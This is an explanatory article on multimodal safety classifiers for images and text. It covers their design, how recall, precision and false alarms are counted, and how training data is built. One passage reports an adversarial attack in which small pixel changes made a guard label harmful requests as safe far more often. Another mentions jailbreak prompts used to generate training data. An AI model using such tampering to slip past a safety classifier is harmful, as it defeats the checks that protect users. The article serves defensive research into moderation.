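# Safety Classifiers for Images and Multi-Image Inputs: Recall, False Alarms and Generalisation

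## What a multimodal guard model is and how its errors are counted

A multimodal guard model is a classifier that takes images and text as input and labels them safe or unsafe under a written policy. Companies run these guards alongside chat assistants and image generators, and researchers use them to filter the image collections used to train other models. Developers have trained many of these guards on one image at a time, but users can now attach several images to one request. If the training does not carry over to such requests, operators cannot easily notice, because the guard labels the harmful cases it misses as safe.

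Most current guards are themselves vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. An assistant that answers questions about a photograph is one example. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes three parts: a visual encoder that turns the image into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers that represent its content), a language model that processes the words and generates the output, and a fusion mechanism that lets the language model use the image vectors along with the words. To make a guard, developers usually take an existing vision-language model and fine-tune it, which means they continue its training on a smaller, specialised set of examples. The guard then produces a short verdict instead of a free answer. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Llama Guard 4, which Meta released in 2025, outputs either "safe", or "unsafe" and a list of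 the policy categories that the content violates.

### Filtering inputs and filtering outputs

Developers can train an assistant to refuse harmful requests and also add a separate classifier, or guard, that checks its inputs and outputs. Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, point out that an attacker then has to get past both the assistant's training and the guard. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in its second key update, calls this layering defence-in-depth, which limits the damage when a single safeguard fails. A separate guard also lets an operator set the rules for one product without retraining the assistant. *Shieldstral* (2026), which presents a small guard with adjustable rules, gives the example of content that suits a cybersecurity research tool but could do serious harm on a mental health platform.

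Input filtering means that the guard classifies the user's request before the assistant answers. Output filtering means that the guard classifies the answer before the user sees it. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 4 Model Card* (2025), an input filter catches unsafe content early, whereas an output filter lets the assistant try to answer an unsafe request safely and blocks the exchange only if the answer is unsafe. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced safety violations more than output filtering did, but also raised the overall refusal rate more. Meta gives no figures for either effect and warns that other users may see different results. The higher refusal rate is plausible because an input filter blocks some requests that the assistant would have handled well by itself, which adds refusals without preventing harm.

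Operators can use both filters, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) suggests how much this helps. OpenAI checks both the request and the generated picture. To test these checks, it wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images and obtained 3,112 pictures, 685 of which an automated grader judged to violate policy. The prompt checks caught 529 of the 685 (77.2%) and the image checks caught 598 (87.3%). At least one caught 658 (96.1%), and 27 got past both. If the two checks had failed independently, about 20 would have got past both, so they miss the same pictures slightly more often than they would by chance. OpenAI published no false positive rate for this test, so it is unknown how many requests were wrongly blocked.

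Output filtering is also more robust to image tampering. Chi and colleagues, who had full access to their own guard's parameters, altered the pixels of images in 100 harmful conversations to make the guard more likely to label them safe. Small alterations raised the share of harmful requests labelled safe from 21% to 70%, and the share of harmful responses labelled safe from 6% to 22%. When judging responses, the guard relied mainly on their text, which someone editing the image does not control. Chi and colleagues recommend checking both requests and responses.

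### The three judgement targets

A guard can judge an image alone, a user's request together with an image, or an assistant's response together with the image and request. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) writes these three targets as *I*, (*I*, *q*) and (*I*, *q*, *a*).

Judging an image alone means comparing only its content with the policy. In *LlavaGuard*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) built a guard for this task to audit image datasets and the output of image generators. They note that some countries allow cannabis and others forbid it. The same photograph of a cannabis plant could therefore break one operator's policy and comply with another's.

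To classify a request, the guard has to consider the words and the image together. "How do I buy this" is a shopping question when it accompanies a photograph of a kettle, but a request for help with a drug crime when the photograph shows a packet of heroin. A filter that receives only the text cannot tell the two apart. Chi and colleagues use this example to explain why their guard does worse on requests than on responses. If the picture contains several objects, the safety of the request depends on which one the user means, and sometimes nobody can tell. Chi and colleagues advise classifying the response in such cases.

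*Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) sorts pairs of image and text into five types, following an earlier scheme called HoliSafe:

- image, text and combination are all safe;
- image and text are each safe, but the combination is unsafe;
- the image is safe, but the text and the combination are unsafe;
- the text is safe, but the image and the combination are unsafe;
- image, text and combination are all unsafe.

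The heroin request could fall under the second or the fourth type, depending on whether the policy forbids the photograph itself. Several images that are each harmless alone can also be harmful together, with a second image playing the role that the text plays in the heroin request.

Judging a response requires the whole exchange. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives a text-only example in which a user asks a safe question, how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant gives an unsafe answer by suggesting stealing one from a zoo. With images, under the policy that Chi and colleagues used, a user is allowed to show a photograph of a real person and ask what makes her famous, but an answer that tries to identify her counts as a privacy violation, even if it names the wrong person.

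One guard can judge more than one target if its instructions change. Meta requires developers to leave out the assistant's response when Llama Guard 4 checks a request, and to include the request as context when it checks a response. Meta did not design the model to classify images on their own. The *Llama Guard 3-11B-vision Model Card* includes a similar restriction for the previous version, and Helff and colleagues found that version inadequate for moderating images, so a guard's score on one target is poor evidence of how well it judges another.

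### Policies and hazard categories

A policy defines what the guard should flag, usually as a list of hazards. Meta's Llama Guard 4 follows a taxonomy from MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) defines a hazard as a single source or situation with a potential for harm. Llama Guard 4's list has 13 categories that apply to text and images: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, defamation, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, and elections. A fourteenth, code interpreter abuse, applies to text only.

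Some of these categories are stricter than their names suggest. "Specialised advice" covers financial, medical and legal advice, so a correct answer about the dose of a medicine can count as unsafe. Other lists use different categories. The MLCommons benchmark *AILuminate* (2025) has 12, grouped into physical, nonphysical and contextual hazards. LlavaGuard has nine, and Wang and colleagues use 15 with 55 subcategories. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* that the lack of a common standard makes it hard to combine datasets.

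Some newer guards, called policy-adaptive guards, take their policy as text at the time of use. With Ant Group's *SingGuard* (2026), for example, the operator supplies a set of rules, and the guard may label content "safe" if none of them covers it, even if the content is plainly risky. Misses and false alarms exist only relative to a policy, so two guards that disagree about a picture may both be right under their own rules.

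### Counting the errors

Suppose that 1,000 requests reach a guard and that 100 of them truly violate the policy. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | Guard flags | Guard passes | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Truly unsafe | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Truly safe | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Five measures follow from the table:

- Recall is the share of truly unsafe cases that the guard flags: 80 / 100 = 80%.
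- The false positive rate is the share of truly safe cases that the guard flags: 45 / 900 = 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly unsafe: 80 / 125 = 64%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) = 0.71.
- Prevalence is the share of all incoming cases that are truly unsafe: 100 / 1,000 = 10%.

The harmonic mean lies closer to the lower of its two components, so a guard needs both high recall and high precision to get a high F1. F1 does not count the 855 safe requests that the guard correctly let through.

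Many guards produce a score before they produce a verdict, and the threshold is the score above which the system flags a case. *Shieldstral* asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether the content promotes violence, and compares the model's raw scores for the two possible answers:

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

The result lies between 0 and 1, and the system flags content when the result exceeds 0.5. Lowering this threshold can only raise recall and the false positive rate or leave them unchanged, so a recall figure means little by itself. Chi and colleagues compared their guard with GPT-4o mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model, on requests with images. GPT-4o mini had a recall of 94.3%, compared with 62.3% for the guard, but it also flagged 68.1% of the safe requests, compared with 5.2% for the guard. Part of that excess may come from the scoring, because Chi and colleagues counted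 GPT-4o mini's refusals to classify a request as "unsafe" verdicts.

Prevalence has a large effect on precision. With recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and prevalence *p*:

precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

The guard in the table has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. If only 1% of requests are unsafe, then among 10,000 requests it flags 80 of the 100 unsafe ones and 495 of the 9,900 safe ones. Precision falls from 64% to about 14% and F1 from 0.71 to 0.24, although the guard has not changed.

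Published tests tend to contain a much higher share of unsafe material than ordinary traffic is likely to. Chi and colleagues report a precision of 89.1% for requests, which, together with their recall and false positive rate, implies that about 41% of the test requests were unsafe. If only 1% of requests were unsafe, the same guard would have a precision of about 11%, so roughly nine in ten of the requests it flagged would be safe. Recall and the false positive rate are better for comparing guards because a change in prevalence alone does not alter them. They can still shift when real traffic contains easier or harder cases than the test.

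How much harm gets through also depends on prevalence. OpenAI reran its adversarial prompts in a "thinking" mode, in which the image generator more often turns a forbidden request into an acceptable picture. The share of images that violated policy fell from 22.0% to 6.7%. The combined checks caught a smaller share of these violating images, 87.5% instead of 96.1%, but the share of all outputs that ended up safe was almost the same in the two modes, at 99.2% and 99.1%.

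### From nudity detectors to guards for several images

Early image filters were narrow in scope. NudeNet, from 2019, detects nudity with a convolutional network, an older design for image recognition, and *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) describes a similar detector from the dating app Bumble. Other classifiers build on CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in a shared space. Q16, for example, checks whether an image's vector is closer to a learned vector for "morally positive" or to one for "morally negative". *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested five of these older classifiers on about 10,000 images in 11 categories of harm. Most covered only a few categories, while vision-language models recognised a wider range. The older systems are now mainly of historical interest, but newer work such as *SafeVision* (2025)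 includes them as baselines.

The first guard models for conversations handled only text. Inan and colleagues released the first Llama Guard in December 2023 because the moderation services of the time enforced fixed policies and did not distinguish a user's message from an assistant's. They knew of no earlier work that had treated the two as separate classification tasks. LlavaGuard followed in June 2024 for images alone. In November 2024 Chi and colleagues presented Llama Guard 3 Vision, which accepts one image and which Meta believed to be the first safety classifier for conversations about images. Llama Guard 4 (2025) accepts several images, and *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) also covers video and audio. However, the guard that Singh and colleagues released in August 2026 still accepts only one image.

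## How a guard turns images and text into a verdict

In an example from the previous section, a user sends a photograph of a packet of heroin and writes "How do I buy this". A guard built on a vision-language model converts the photograph and the words into one sequence, processes it together with its policy, and then produces a verdict. Guards differ most in this last step. Llama Guard 4 generates a label, while others compute a score or write out their reasoning first. The form of the verdict affects how long the check takes and whether an operator can adjust the guard's strictness without retraining it.

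### From pixels to the language model

A language model works on tokens, which for text are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector. The visual encoder typically divides the photograph into small square patches and computes vectors for them. The model converts these vectors to the same size as the text vectors and puts the resulting image tokens in the same sequence as the text tokens.

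*Shieldstral 1.0 3B* describes the whole sequence for Shieldstral, a guard that the French company Mistral released in August 2026. The sequence begins with a fixed instruction to answer only "yes" or "no", followed by three fields: the context and strictness of the check, a yes-or-no question that expresses the policy, and the content to judge. For the heroin request, an operator could ask for a low tolerance in the first field and write "Does this content seek help with a drug crime?" in the second. The third would hold the photograph, followed by the user's words.

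The order matters because Shieldstral's language model is causal, so it processes each token using only that token and the ones before it. The policy comes first, so it can influence how the model processes the image tokens. "How do I buy this" comes after the photograph, so the vector for "this" can take in information about the packet. Attention makes this possible by updating each token's vector with a weighted mixture of information from other tokens. The model computes the verdict at the last position, where it can draw on the policy, the picture and the words.

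The visual encoder does not receive the policy or the user's words. If its output leaves out a small but decisive detail, such as the writing on the packet, the language model cannot recover it.

This general design allows more than one image, because the tokens of a second image can follow those of the first and attention can then combine the two. However, Shieldstral's documented format allows only one image. Mistral also advises operators to keep images and text together within 32,000 tokens, the sequence length on which it trained the model.

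### Early fusion and Llama Guard 4

Llama Guard 4 accepts several images and uses early fusion, in which image and text tokens enter the same language model together at the start. It inherits this design from Llama 4, Meta's 2025 family of general-purpose models. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) explains that early fusion allowed joint pre-training on large amounts of unlabelled text, images and video. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from general data. Meta's *Llama 4 models* contrasts this approach with "separate, frozen multimodal weights". Frozen weights are parameters that stay unchanged during training.

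Meta trained the visual encoder separately, starting from MetaCLIP, an existing image-text model, and training it alongside a frozen Llama model so that its output would suit the language model. Meta pre-trained Llama 4 on inputs of up to 48 images and reports good results with up to eight in later tests. Those tests covered general image understanding, so they do not show that a guard built from Llama 4 can judge the safety of eight images.

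Meta made the guard from Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of Scout's mixture-of-experts layers has 17 large blocks of parameters, called experts, where many language models have a single block. The shared expert processes every token, and a small component called a router also sends each token to one of the other 16, the routed experts. Scout therefore uses only 17 billion of its 109 billion parameters for any one token.

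To make Llama Guard 4, Meta deleted the routers and routed experts, keeping only the shared expert in each of these layers. The result is a dense model, in which the language model uses the same parameters for every token. It has 12 billion parameters, about 11% of Scout's total, and runs on a single graphics processor. The shared expert was the natural part to keep because it had processed every token in pre-training, while each routed expert had processed only the tokens sent to it.

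Meta did no further pre-training after the deletion, so the safety fine-tuning also had to repair any damage the deletion had caused. Llama Guard 4's visual encoder has the same design as Scout's, so the losses are more likely to be in how the model interprets images than in how it encodes them. Meta compared the new guard with earlier Llama Guard models but not with a guard made from the whole of Scout, so the size of the losses is unknown.

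### A generated label with categories

Llama Guard 4 generates its verdict as text, one token at a time. In Meta's example, the request "how do I make a bomb?" produces "unsafe" on one line and "S9", the code for indiscriminate weapons, on the next. For the heroin request, the correct output would be "unsafe" and "S2", the code for non-violent crimes, which include drug crimes. Meta's sample code generates at most ten tokens and picks the most probable token at each step, so the verdict involves no randomness.

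The codes let an operator treat different violations differently. A medical service could ignore verdicts that cite only specialised advice. The model also computes a probability for the word "unsafe", but the generated text does not include it, so a request the model rates only slightly more likely to be unsafe than safe gets the same label as one it rates almost certainly unsafe.

### A score from "yes" and "no"

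Shieldstral makes direct use of such probabilities. Its score, introduced in the previous section, compares the model's raw values for "yes" and "no", which are called logits. Suppose that for the heroin request z_yes = 1.2 and z_no = 0.4. Then:

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)) = 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.49) = 0.69

The system flags the request at the default threshold of 0.5 but would let it through at 0.7. The score depends only on the difference between the two logits, here 0.8, so adding the same amount to both leaves it unchanged. Mistral's sample code can therefore use the logarithms of the two probabilities, which differ from the logits by the same constant.

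The score measures how strongly the model favours "yes" over "no", not how severe the harm would be. A score of 0.69 means a 69% chance that the content violates the policy only if the score is calibrated, so that about 69% of cases scored near 0.69 are violations. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes the score as calibrated, but the benchmark results in the technical report, *Shieldstral*, all use a threshold of 0.5 and so provide little information about the rest of the scale.

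The same threshold of 0.5 can also give different recall and precision in different versions of a guard. Before any safety training, the underlying model, Ministral-3B, never flagged a violation in Mistral's test of unfamiliar policies. A version that Mistral trained on public datasets had a recall of 46.0% and a precision of 90.8%. Adding machine-written examples raised recall to 95.0% and lowered precision to 75.9%. The final guard, a weighted blend of the parameters of three versions, had a recall of 85.7% and a precision of 92.0%. Operators should therefore retest their threshold when they install a new version.

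Shieldstral answers one question per forward pass, in which the input goes through the model once and the model generates a single token. An operator who wants to know which of ten rules a post violates therefore has to run the guard ten times. Listing all ten rules in the first field and asking "Is this content unsafe?" takes only one pass, but it returns one number without a category.

### Five ordered levels

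SafeAtlas Guard, which Wang and colleagues released with their dataset, sorts content into five ordered levels: safe core, safe leaning disputed, boundary uncertain, unsafe leaning disputed and unsafe core. They started from Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, in versions with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned the model to write a safety level and a harm category as text. Then they froze it and trained several heads, small networks that turn the model's internal vector at the last token into a prediction.

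The ordinal head, which predicts the safety level, reduces that vector to a single number, *r*, and compares it with four learned cut-off points, β₁ < β₂ < β₃ < β₄. The probability that the content lies above level *k* is:

P(level > k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − β_k))), for k = 1, 2, 3, 4

Suppose that these cumulative probabilities are 0.95, 0.85, 0.65 and 0.25. Subtracting each from the one before it, and the first from 1, gives the probabilities of the individual levels:

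| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The predicted level is the most probable one, here level 4. To get a continuous score, the guard computes the average level, μ, weighted by these probabilities, and stretches it to a scale from 0 to 100:

μ = 1 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.20 + 4 × 0.40 + 5 × 0.25 = 3.70

s = 100(μ − 1)/4 = 100 × 2.70 / 4 = 67.5

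This construction is meant to preserve the order of the levels. If a model learns the five labels only as text, its training doesn't penalise mistaking level 5 for level 1 more than mistaking it for level 4. Wang and colleagues also softened the training targets because neighbouring levels are hard to tell apart. With their settings, the target for a level 4 example puts about 54% of the probability on level 4 and 22% each on levels 3 and 5. The softening also compresses the scale, so a head that reproduced the targets exactly would give the clearest unsafe cases a score of about 92, not 100.

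Small differences in the score are a poor guide to which example people consider riskier. Wang and colleagues had five people judge which example was riskier in each of 600 pairs, and took the most common answer. People chose the higher-scored example in 96.6% of pairs when the scores differed by 50 points or more, but in only 34.4% when they differed by less than 5 points. In those closer pairs, they often called the two equal.

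For requests and responses, a high score means that other guards would probably flag the content, not that the content is severe. Wang and colleagues derived the levels from the agreement among three existing guards, so a request for shoplifting tips gets the same level as a request for nerve gas if all three guards call it unsafe.

SafeAtlas Guard also has heads that predict the harm category and the verdicts of the three existing guards, including Llama Guard 4. The largest version reproduced Llama Guard 4's verdict in 90.2% of cases, so an operator can estimate that verdict without running Llama Guard 4. The risk score does not include these predictions.

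### Written reasoning before the label

GuardReasoner-VL (2025), which handles text and images, and its successor GuardReasoner-Omni write an explanation before giving a verdict. For the heroin request, the explanation might identify the packet, connect it to the word "this" and conclude that the user wants to buy an illegal drug. *GuardReasoner-Omni* argues that a classifier without an explanation is hard to trust or debug because human moderators cannot check the reasons for its decision.

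GuardReasoner-Omni first trains its model to imitate explanations from larger models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers to the same input and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. An answer gets half a point for a correct verdict on the request and half a point for a correct verdict on the response. Excessive length lowers the score only if both verdicts are correct, so training does not push the model to shorten its reasoning on cases it still gets wrong.

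The penalty shortened the average output of the 3-billion-parameter version by more than a third, to 177 tokens, compared with 281 after the same training without it. The extra text evidently did not improve accuracy, since F1 on requests was 86.2% in both cases and F1 on responses rose from 71.4% to 72.8% with the penalty.

### When reasoning pays for its delay

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) examines whether a guard needs the explanation. Na built ResponseGuard, a 2-billion-parameter guard that gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning. It compares the model's vector at the last token with six learned reference vectors, two for safe and four for harmful content, and turns the similarities into a probability of harm. Na trained it on the same examples as GuardReasoner-VL, but without the explanations.

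ResponseGuard took 68 milliseconds to reach a verdict, plus 88 milliseconds if there was an image. On the same graphics processor, the 3-billion-parameter GuardReasoner-VL generated about 238 tokens and took 10.1 seconds. The table gives F1 in percent for both guards and for "Eco", a version of GuardReasoner-VL with somewhat shorter reasoning.

| What the guard judges | ResponseGuard | GuardReasoner-VL | GuardReasoner-VL Eco |
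|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Responses, text only | 79.7 | 78.8 | 79.3 |
| Responses, with an image | 71.6 | 71.2 | 72.0 |
| Requests, text only | 77.8 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Requests, with an image | 82.4 | 86.5 | 85.8 |
| Images alone | 65.5 | 70.9 | 66.8 |

Ten seconds of reasoning brought no clear benefit for responses, with or without an image. The reasoning guard was ahead by about one point for text requests, about four points for requests with an image, and more than five points for images alone.

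Na suspects that this advantage has little to do with reasoning and that perception is the limit, because both guards use a frozen visual encoder. As evidence, Na found that GuardReasoner-VL put only about 6% of its attention on image tokens when giving its verdict, compared with 47% if attention had been spread evenly. However, the model's explanation may already describe the image by then, in which case the model no longer needs the image tokens. Na did not test an unfrozen encoder and presents the idea as a hypothesis.

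On images alone, the Eco version of the guard scored four points lower than the standard version and only about one point above ResponseGuard. A weak encoder cannot easily explain a gap between two variants of the same guard. Either the standard version's longer reasoning helps with images, or the gap comes from chance or other details of training.

Na also had GuardReasoner-VL write its explanation five times for the same input. The verdict changed in 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases, and longer explanations were no more accurate than shorter ones. Na infers that the verdict is largely fixed before the guard starts writing. If so, the explanation may not show a moderator the real reason for the decision. But stable verdicts are weak evidence for this, because sound reasoning would also produce the same verdict each time.

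A controlled comparison would be more convincing, but the new study doesn't include one for images. Its two guards differ in size, underlying model and training method. For text, Na ran a controlled comparison in an earlier study, removing only the reasoning from a guard and keeping the same underlying model, and found no change in accuracy. Reasoning therefore looks hard to justify for text, but it may raise F1 by a few points for requests with images.

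The delay also matters less for requests. A guard checks a request once, before the assistant answers, but the user may see a response while the assistant is still writing it. ResponseGuard is fast enough to recheck the response after every sentence. In Na's test it stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they were complete, typically after the first 7% of the text. It also interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers, which would be unacceptable in most products. Repeated checks probably contribute, since each one is another chance for a false alarm.

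Reasoning may also help a guard apply an unfamiliar policy. On a text benchmark of policies that Shieldstral was not trained on, gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI guard that reasons before its verdict, had an F1 of 94.1%, compared with 91.3% for Shieldstral. *Shieldstral* attributes the difference partly to reasoning, which can break a new policy down into familiar ones, and partly to the OpenAI model's size, which is almost seven times Shieldstral's. Na recommends a fast guard for every response and a reasoning guard only for requests whose intent is unclear.

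### Which verdicts let an operator move the threshold

Shieldstral, SafeAtlas Guard and ResponseGuard all return a continuous score, so operators can change the threshold without retraining. They can also rank cases by score so that human reviewers start with the most suspicious ones. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* states that operators have to run the model themselves, so everyone who uses it has access to its score.

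Llama Guard 4's standard output has no threshold to adjust, but an operator who runs the model can use the probability it assigns to "unsafe" as a score. Wang and colleagues tried something similar with the version of their guard that writes one of the five levels as text. When they computed a score from the probabilities of the five labels, average F1 over 11 tests rose from about 78% to about 80%, close to the ordinal head's result. Some of the gain may come from the thresholds, which they set separately for each test. They did not try this with Llama Guard 4, whose probabilities may be less informative because it has only two labels.

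The same method fails with a guard that reasons first. Na found that 99.8% of GuardReasoner-VL's scores were practically 0 or 1, probably because the conclusion already appears in the explanation before the model generates the label. When the guard was allowed to flag only 1% of safe cases, it kept about a tenth of its recall. An operator could instead generate several explanations and count how many end in "unsafe". That would multiply a ten-second delay, and most cases would still score 0 or 1 because the verdict rarely changes between explanations.

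A continuous score also shows which cases are doubtful. ResponseGuard's error rate fell from 17.2% to 5.5% when Na excluded the half of all cases about which the guard was least confident. For cases with images, it fell from 20.1% to 8.4%. An operator could send the excluded cases to a slower reasoning guard or to a person.

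## Training data and where the labels come from

Safety classifiers learn from labelled examples, and developers can find far more labelled text than labelled images. Many developers fill the gap with ordinary photographs and computer-generated pictures, and use other models for much of the labelling. As a result, a classifier can learn to repeat the labelling model's mistakes.

### Why unsafe images are scarce

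*Shieldstral* gives two reasons for the shortage. Public collections of labelled images are fewer and smaller than those of text, and they cover fewer kinds of harm. A language model can also turn a harmless sentence into a harmful one, but it cannot produce an unsafe photograph. Wang and colleagues list eight earlier multimodal safety datasets, which range from about 2,000 to about 100,000 examples. The one Helff and colleagues built for LlavaGuard has 4,940. People supervised its safety ratings and categories, while a model wrote the explanations. *SafeVision* notes that older image collections often supply only a category name, without an explanation.

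Image generators can supply some of the missing pictures. Wang and colleagues gathered 211.4 million images from the web and made another 26.8 million with seven generators, using about 1.1 million written descriptions. They used CLIP to compare each picture with more than 8,480 short texts, most of them descriptions of harmful scenes, and kept only pictures that resembled at least one text closely enough. Further filtering and sampling left 746,895 images for training, about one in 320.

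They also removed pictures that their filters flagged as showing minors or identifiable faces. This protects the people shown, but it probably leaves the guard with few examples of harms that involve children or reveal someone's identity.

Chi and colleagues expanded their data differently, by taking text-only conversations from an earlier guard's training set and adding copies with dummy images attached. These examples help the guard handle inputs that contain an image, but they provide no information about harmful images.

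### Shieldstral: one question format for many datasets

Mistral trained Shieldstral on about 54.1 million samples: 45.2 million from public text datasets, 4.4 million texts that a language model rewrote, and 4.5 million multimodal samples. So only about 8% of the samples contain an image.

The public datasets use incompatible labels. Some have only the labels "safe" and "unsafe", while others sort content into dozens of categories. Mistral wrote a program for each dataset to convert its labels into answers to yes-or-no questions. A dataset with two labels yields general questions such as "Is this content harmful?", and one with categories also yields specific questions about violence or hate speech. A language model paraphrased the questions so that the guard would not depend on a fixed wording.

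The instruction before each question states how strict the guard should be. Mistral used strict instructions for attempts to trick a model and for image safety, and lenient ones for datasets about answer quality. This lets a borderline message count as a violation in one dataset and as acceptable in another without giving the guard contradictory examples. Because the image-safety data used strict instructions, the guard may have been trained on few examples of images judged leniently.

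*Shieldstral* describes three questions about an image with accompanying text: whether the image is unsafe, whether the text is unsafe, and whether the two together are unsafe. The combination counts as unsafe if either part is. Suppose a policy allows photographs of heroin but forbids help with buying it. The photograph and the words "How do I buy this" are each acceptable alone, so the rule would label the combination safe, although the request breaks the policy. A guard cannot learn from examples labelled this way to recognise harm that arises only from the combination.

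#### The same content with different questions

Mistral also paired each piece of content with several questions. A message that encourages violence against children is labelled "yes" for questions about safety in general, violence, and violence against children. It is labelled "no" for questions about harms it does not contain or groups it does not target. The guard therefore has to answer the specific question rather than just detect that something is wrong.

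Most messages break only a few of the possible rules, so this method produces more "no" answers than "yes" answers. Mistral repeated the "yes" examples with new wording to balance the two. The total of 54.1 million therefore counts content-question pairs, and there are fewer distinct texts and images.

The method relies on complete labels. If a violent message also advertises drugs, but its dataset records only the violence, a question about drugs is wrongly labelled "no". To reduce such errors, Mistral had an open-source language model check the labels and dropped samples where the model's answer differed from the dataset's label. This removes many mistakes, but it also removes correctly labelled samples that the model got wrong, which are probably some of the hardest and most useful examples.

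To prepare the guard for unfamiliar policies, Mistral gave a language model a harmless text and two similar rules. The model rewrote the text so that it broke one rule but not the other, and wrote a question about each rule. Mistral's rules form a hierarchy of 11 broad classes and 73 specific categories. A text that breaks a specific rule also breaks the broader rules above it, so each rewrite provided several examples with the answer "yes".

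#### Ordinary pictures as safe examples

Mistral could not rewrite pictures in this way, so it varied the questions about them. A language model wrote about 2,000 questions covering 14 kinds of visual harm. About 30% were reversed, such as "Is this image safe from violence?", where the correct answer for a violent picture is "no".

Many of the safe pictures came from general collections made for training object-recognition models. Such pictures are plentiful, but if most safe pictures come from these collections and most unsafe ones from moderation datasets, the guard can partly succeed by learning how the two kinds of collection differ. Mistral countered this with near-miss questions, which ask about a harm related to the one in the picture, so an unsafe picture can also have "no" as its correct answer. But these questions do not supply harmless pictures that resemble harmful ones, such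 as a film prop that looks like a real weapon.

Finally, a second vision-language model scored every pair of image and question, and Mistral discarded pairs that appeared to be mislabelled. Mistral filtered the plentiful "no" examples more strictly than the rare violations, which kept more of the violations but probably left more wrong labels among them.

### What the generated examples changed

*Shieldstral* tests how the rewritten texts affect performance on policies absent from training. The table also gives F1 on Aegis v2, an existing text benchmark, to show the effect on more familiar material. All figures are percentages.

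| Version of the guard | Precision, unseen policies | Recall, unseen policies | F1, unseen policies | F1, Aegis v2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A: public data only | 90.8 | 46.0 | 61.1 | 88.5 |
| B: public and generated data | 75.9 | 95.0 | 84.4 | 87.1 |
| 90% B, 10% general model | 75.9 | 95.7 | 84.6 | 87.4 |
| 60% B, 30% A, 10% general model | 92.0 | 85.7 | 88.7 | 88.0 |

The generated examples raised recall but lowered precision. The recall, precision and accuracy figures from the test imply that version A wrongly flagged about 8% of the samples that did not break the rule in question, and version B about half.

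Those samples were harmful. Mistral built the test from pairs of similar harms, so a text about kidnapping might appear with a question about physical violence. Version B evidently detected that such texts were harmful but often failed to identify which rule they broke. This is surprising, because the generated examples were meant to teach this distinction. Each rewrite produced several "yes" examples but only one "no" example, which may have biased the guard towards answering "yes".

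Merging the versions' parameters solved most of the problem. Adding 10% of the general model to version B left precision unchanged. Precision rose to 92.0% only when version A replaced part of version B, so the improvement came from version A, the more cautious guard. The merged guard wrongly flagged about 13% of non-violating samples.

The same language models wrote the generated training examples and the texts in this test, so part of the gain may come from learning their style. This is unlikely to explain most of the gain, because the merged guard reached an F1 of 91.3% on a separate test set written by other language models. Both tests contain only text, and Mistral published no similar comparison for images, so it is unclear how much the ordinary pictures, the near-miss questions or the filtering helped.

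### SafeAtlas-VL: from three judges to five levels

SafeAtlas-VL, the dataset behind SafeAtlas Guard, has 1,503,284 training examples: 228,727 images to judge alone, 528,916 requests and 745,641 responses. For each image, Wang and colleagues had vision-language models write two ordinary requests and two under jailbreak instructions, which push a model to produce content it would normally refuse. Vision-language models also wrote four responses to each request: one under strict safety instructions, one under none, and two under jailbreak instructions. A different model checked whether each text fitted the image and the intended kind of harm.

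Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o, labelled the images independently. Wang and colleagues kept an image only if the two models agreed, which removed many doubtful images from the training data.

Wang and colleagues treated requests and responses differently. They used three existing guards as judges and took disagreements between them into account. Qwen3Guard takes only text and classifies it as "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", while GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4 also take the image and classify the content as "safe" or "unsafe". This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible combinations. For each one, Wang and colleagues measured how often the content was unsafe according to the labels of two earlier datasets, BeaverTails-V and SPA-VL. They then grouped combinations with similar rates into five levels.

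| Level | Unsafe requests | Unsafe responses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safe core | 2.7% | 6.6% |
| Safe leaning disputed | 21.1% | 29.8% |
| Boundary uncertain | 55.8% | 48.5% |
| Unsafe leaning disputed | 84.7% | 76.9% |
| Unsafe core | 96.5% | 96.6% |

The middle level is close to a coin toss, and a majority vote would have hidden that uncertainty by reducing the label to "safe" or "unsafe". But the judges can also disagree because one of them lacks necessary information. For "How do I buy this" with a photograph of heroin, Qwen3Guard receives only the text and will probably answer "safe". Even if the other two judges recognise the heroin, the request cannot reach the highest level, which requires all three to answer "unsafe". The labels may therefore understate the risk of requests that are harmful only because of their image. This problem affects responses less because their text often reveals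 the harm.

#### What the human checks covered

Reviewers inspected 100 images from each of the 15 harm categories, together with one request and one response per image. They judged 94.3% of these 4,500 items correct, meaning that the item fitted its category and that the request and response fitted the image. They did not check the safety levels. Wang and colleagues used the errors to improve the pipeline before building the final dataset.

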